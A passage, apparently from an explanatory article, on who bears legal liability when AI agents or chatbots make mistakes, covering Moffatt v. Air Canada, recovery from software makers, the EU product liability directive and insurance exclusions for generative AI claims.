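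The rule covers a mistake by the person, so it doesn't directly help when the business's agent makes one. It is unclear whether the rule covers a user whose own agent orders the wrong thing from a shop. Another part of the Act allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed it, which may favour the shop.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early ruling on whether a business is liable when its own software misleads a customer. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow this, and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

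The case concerned a wrong statement rather than a wrong action, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The same reasoning might help a passenger who received a false confirmation, as McCarthy did from Delta, but she would have to show what she lost by relying on it.

A business that compensates a customer for an agent's error may try to recover the money from the agent's maker. Its success usually depends on their contract, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability. It also depends on who was at fault, which the business may be unable to prove without the agent's logs.

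A new European Union product liability directive treats software as a product. People can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence, but only for certain harms, such as injury, damaged property or the loss of private data. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It might cover family photographs that an agent deletes, but not a company's booking records or the price of a missed flight.

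Insurance may not cover the cost of these errors. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage anyway, so a business that wants cover for wrong bookings or refunds has to check whether its professional liability or cyber policy includes them.
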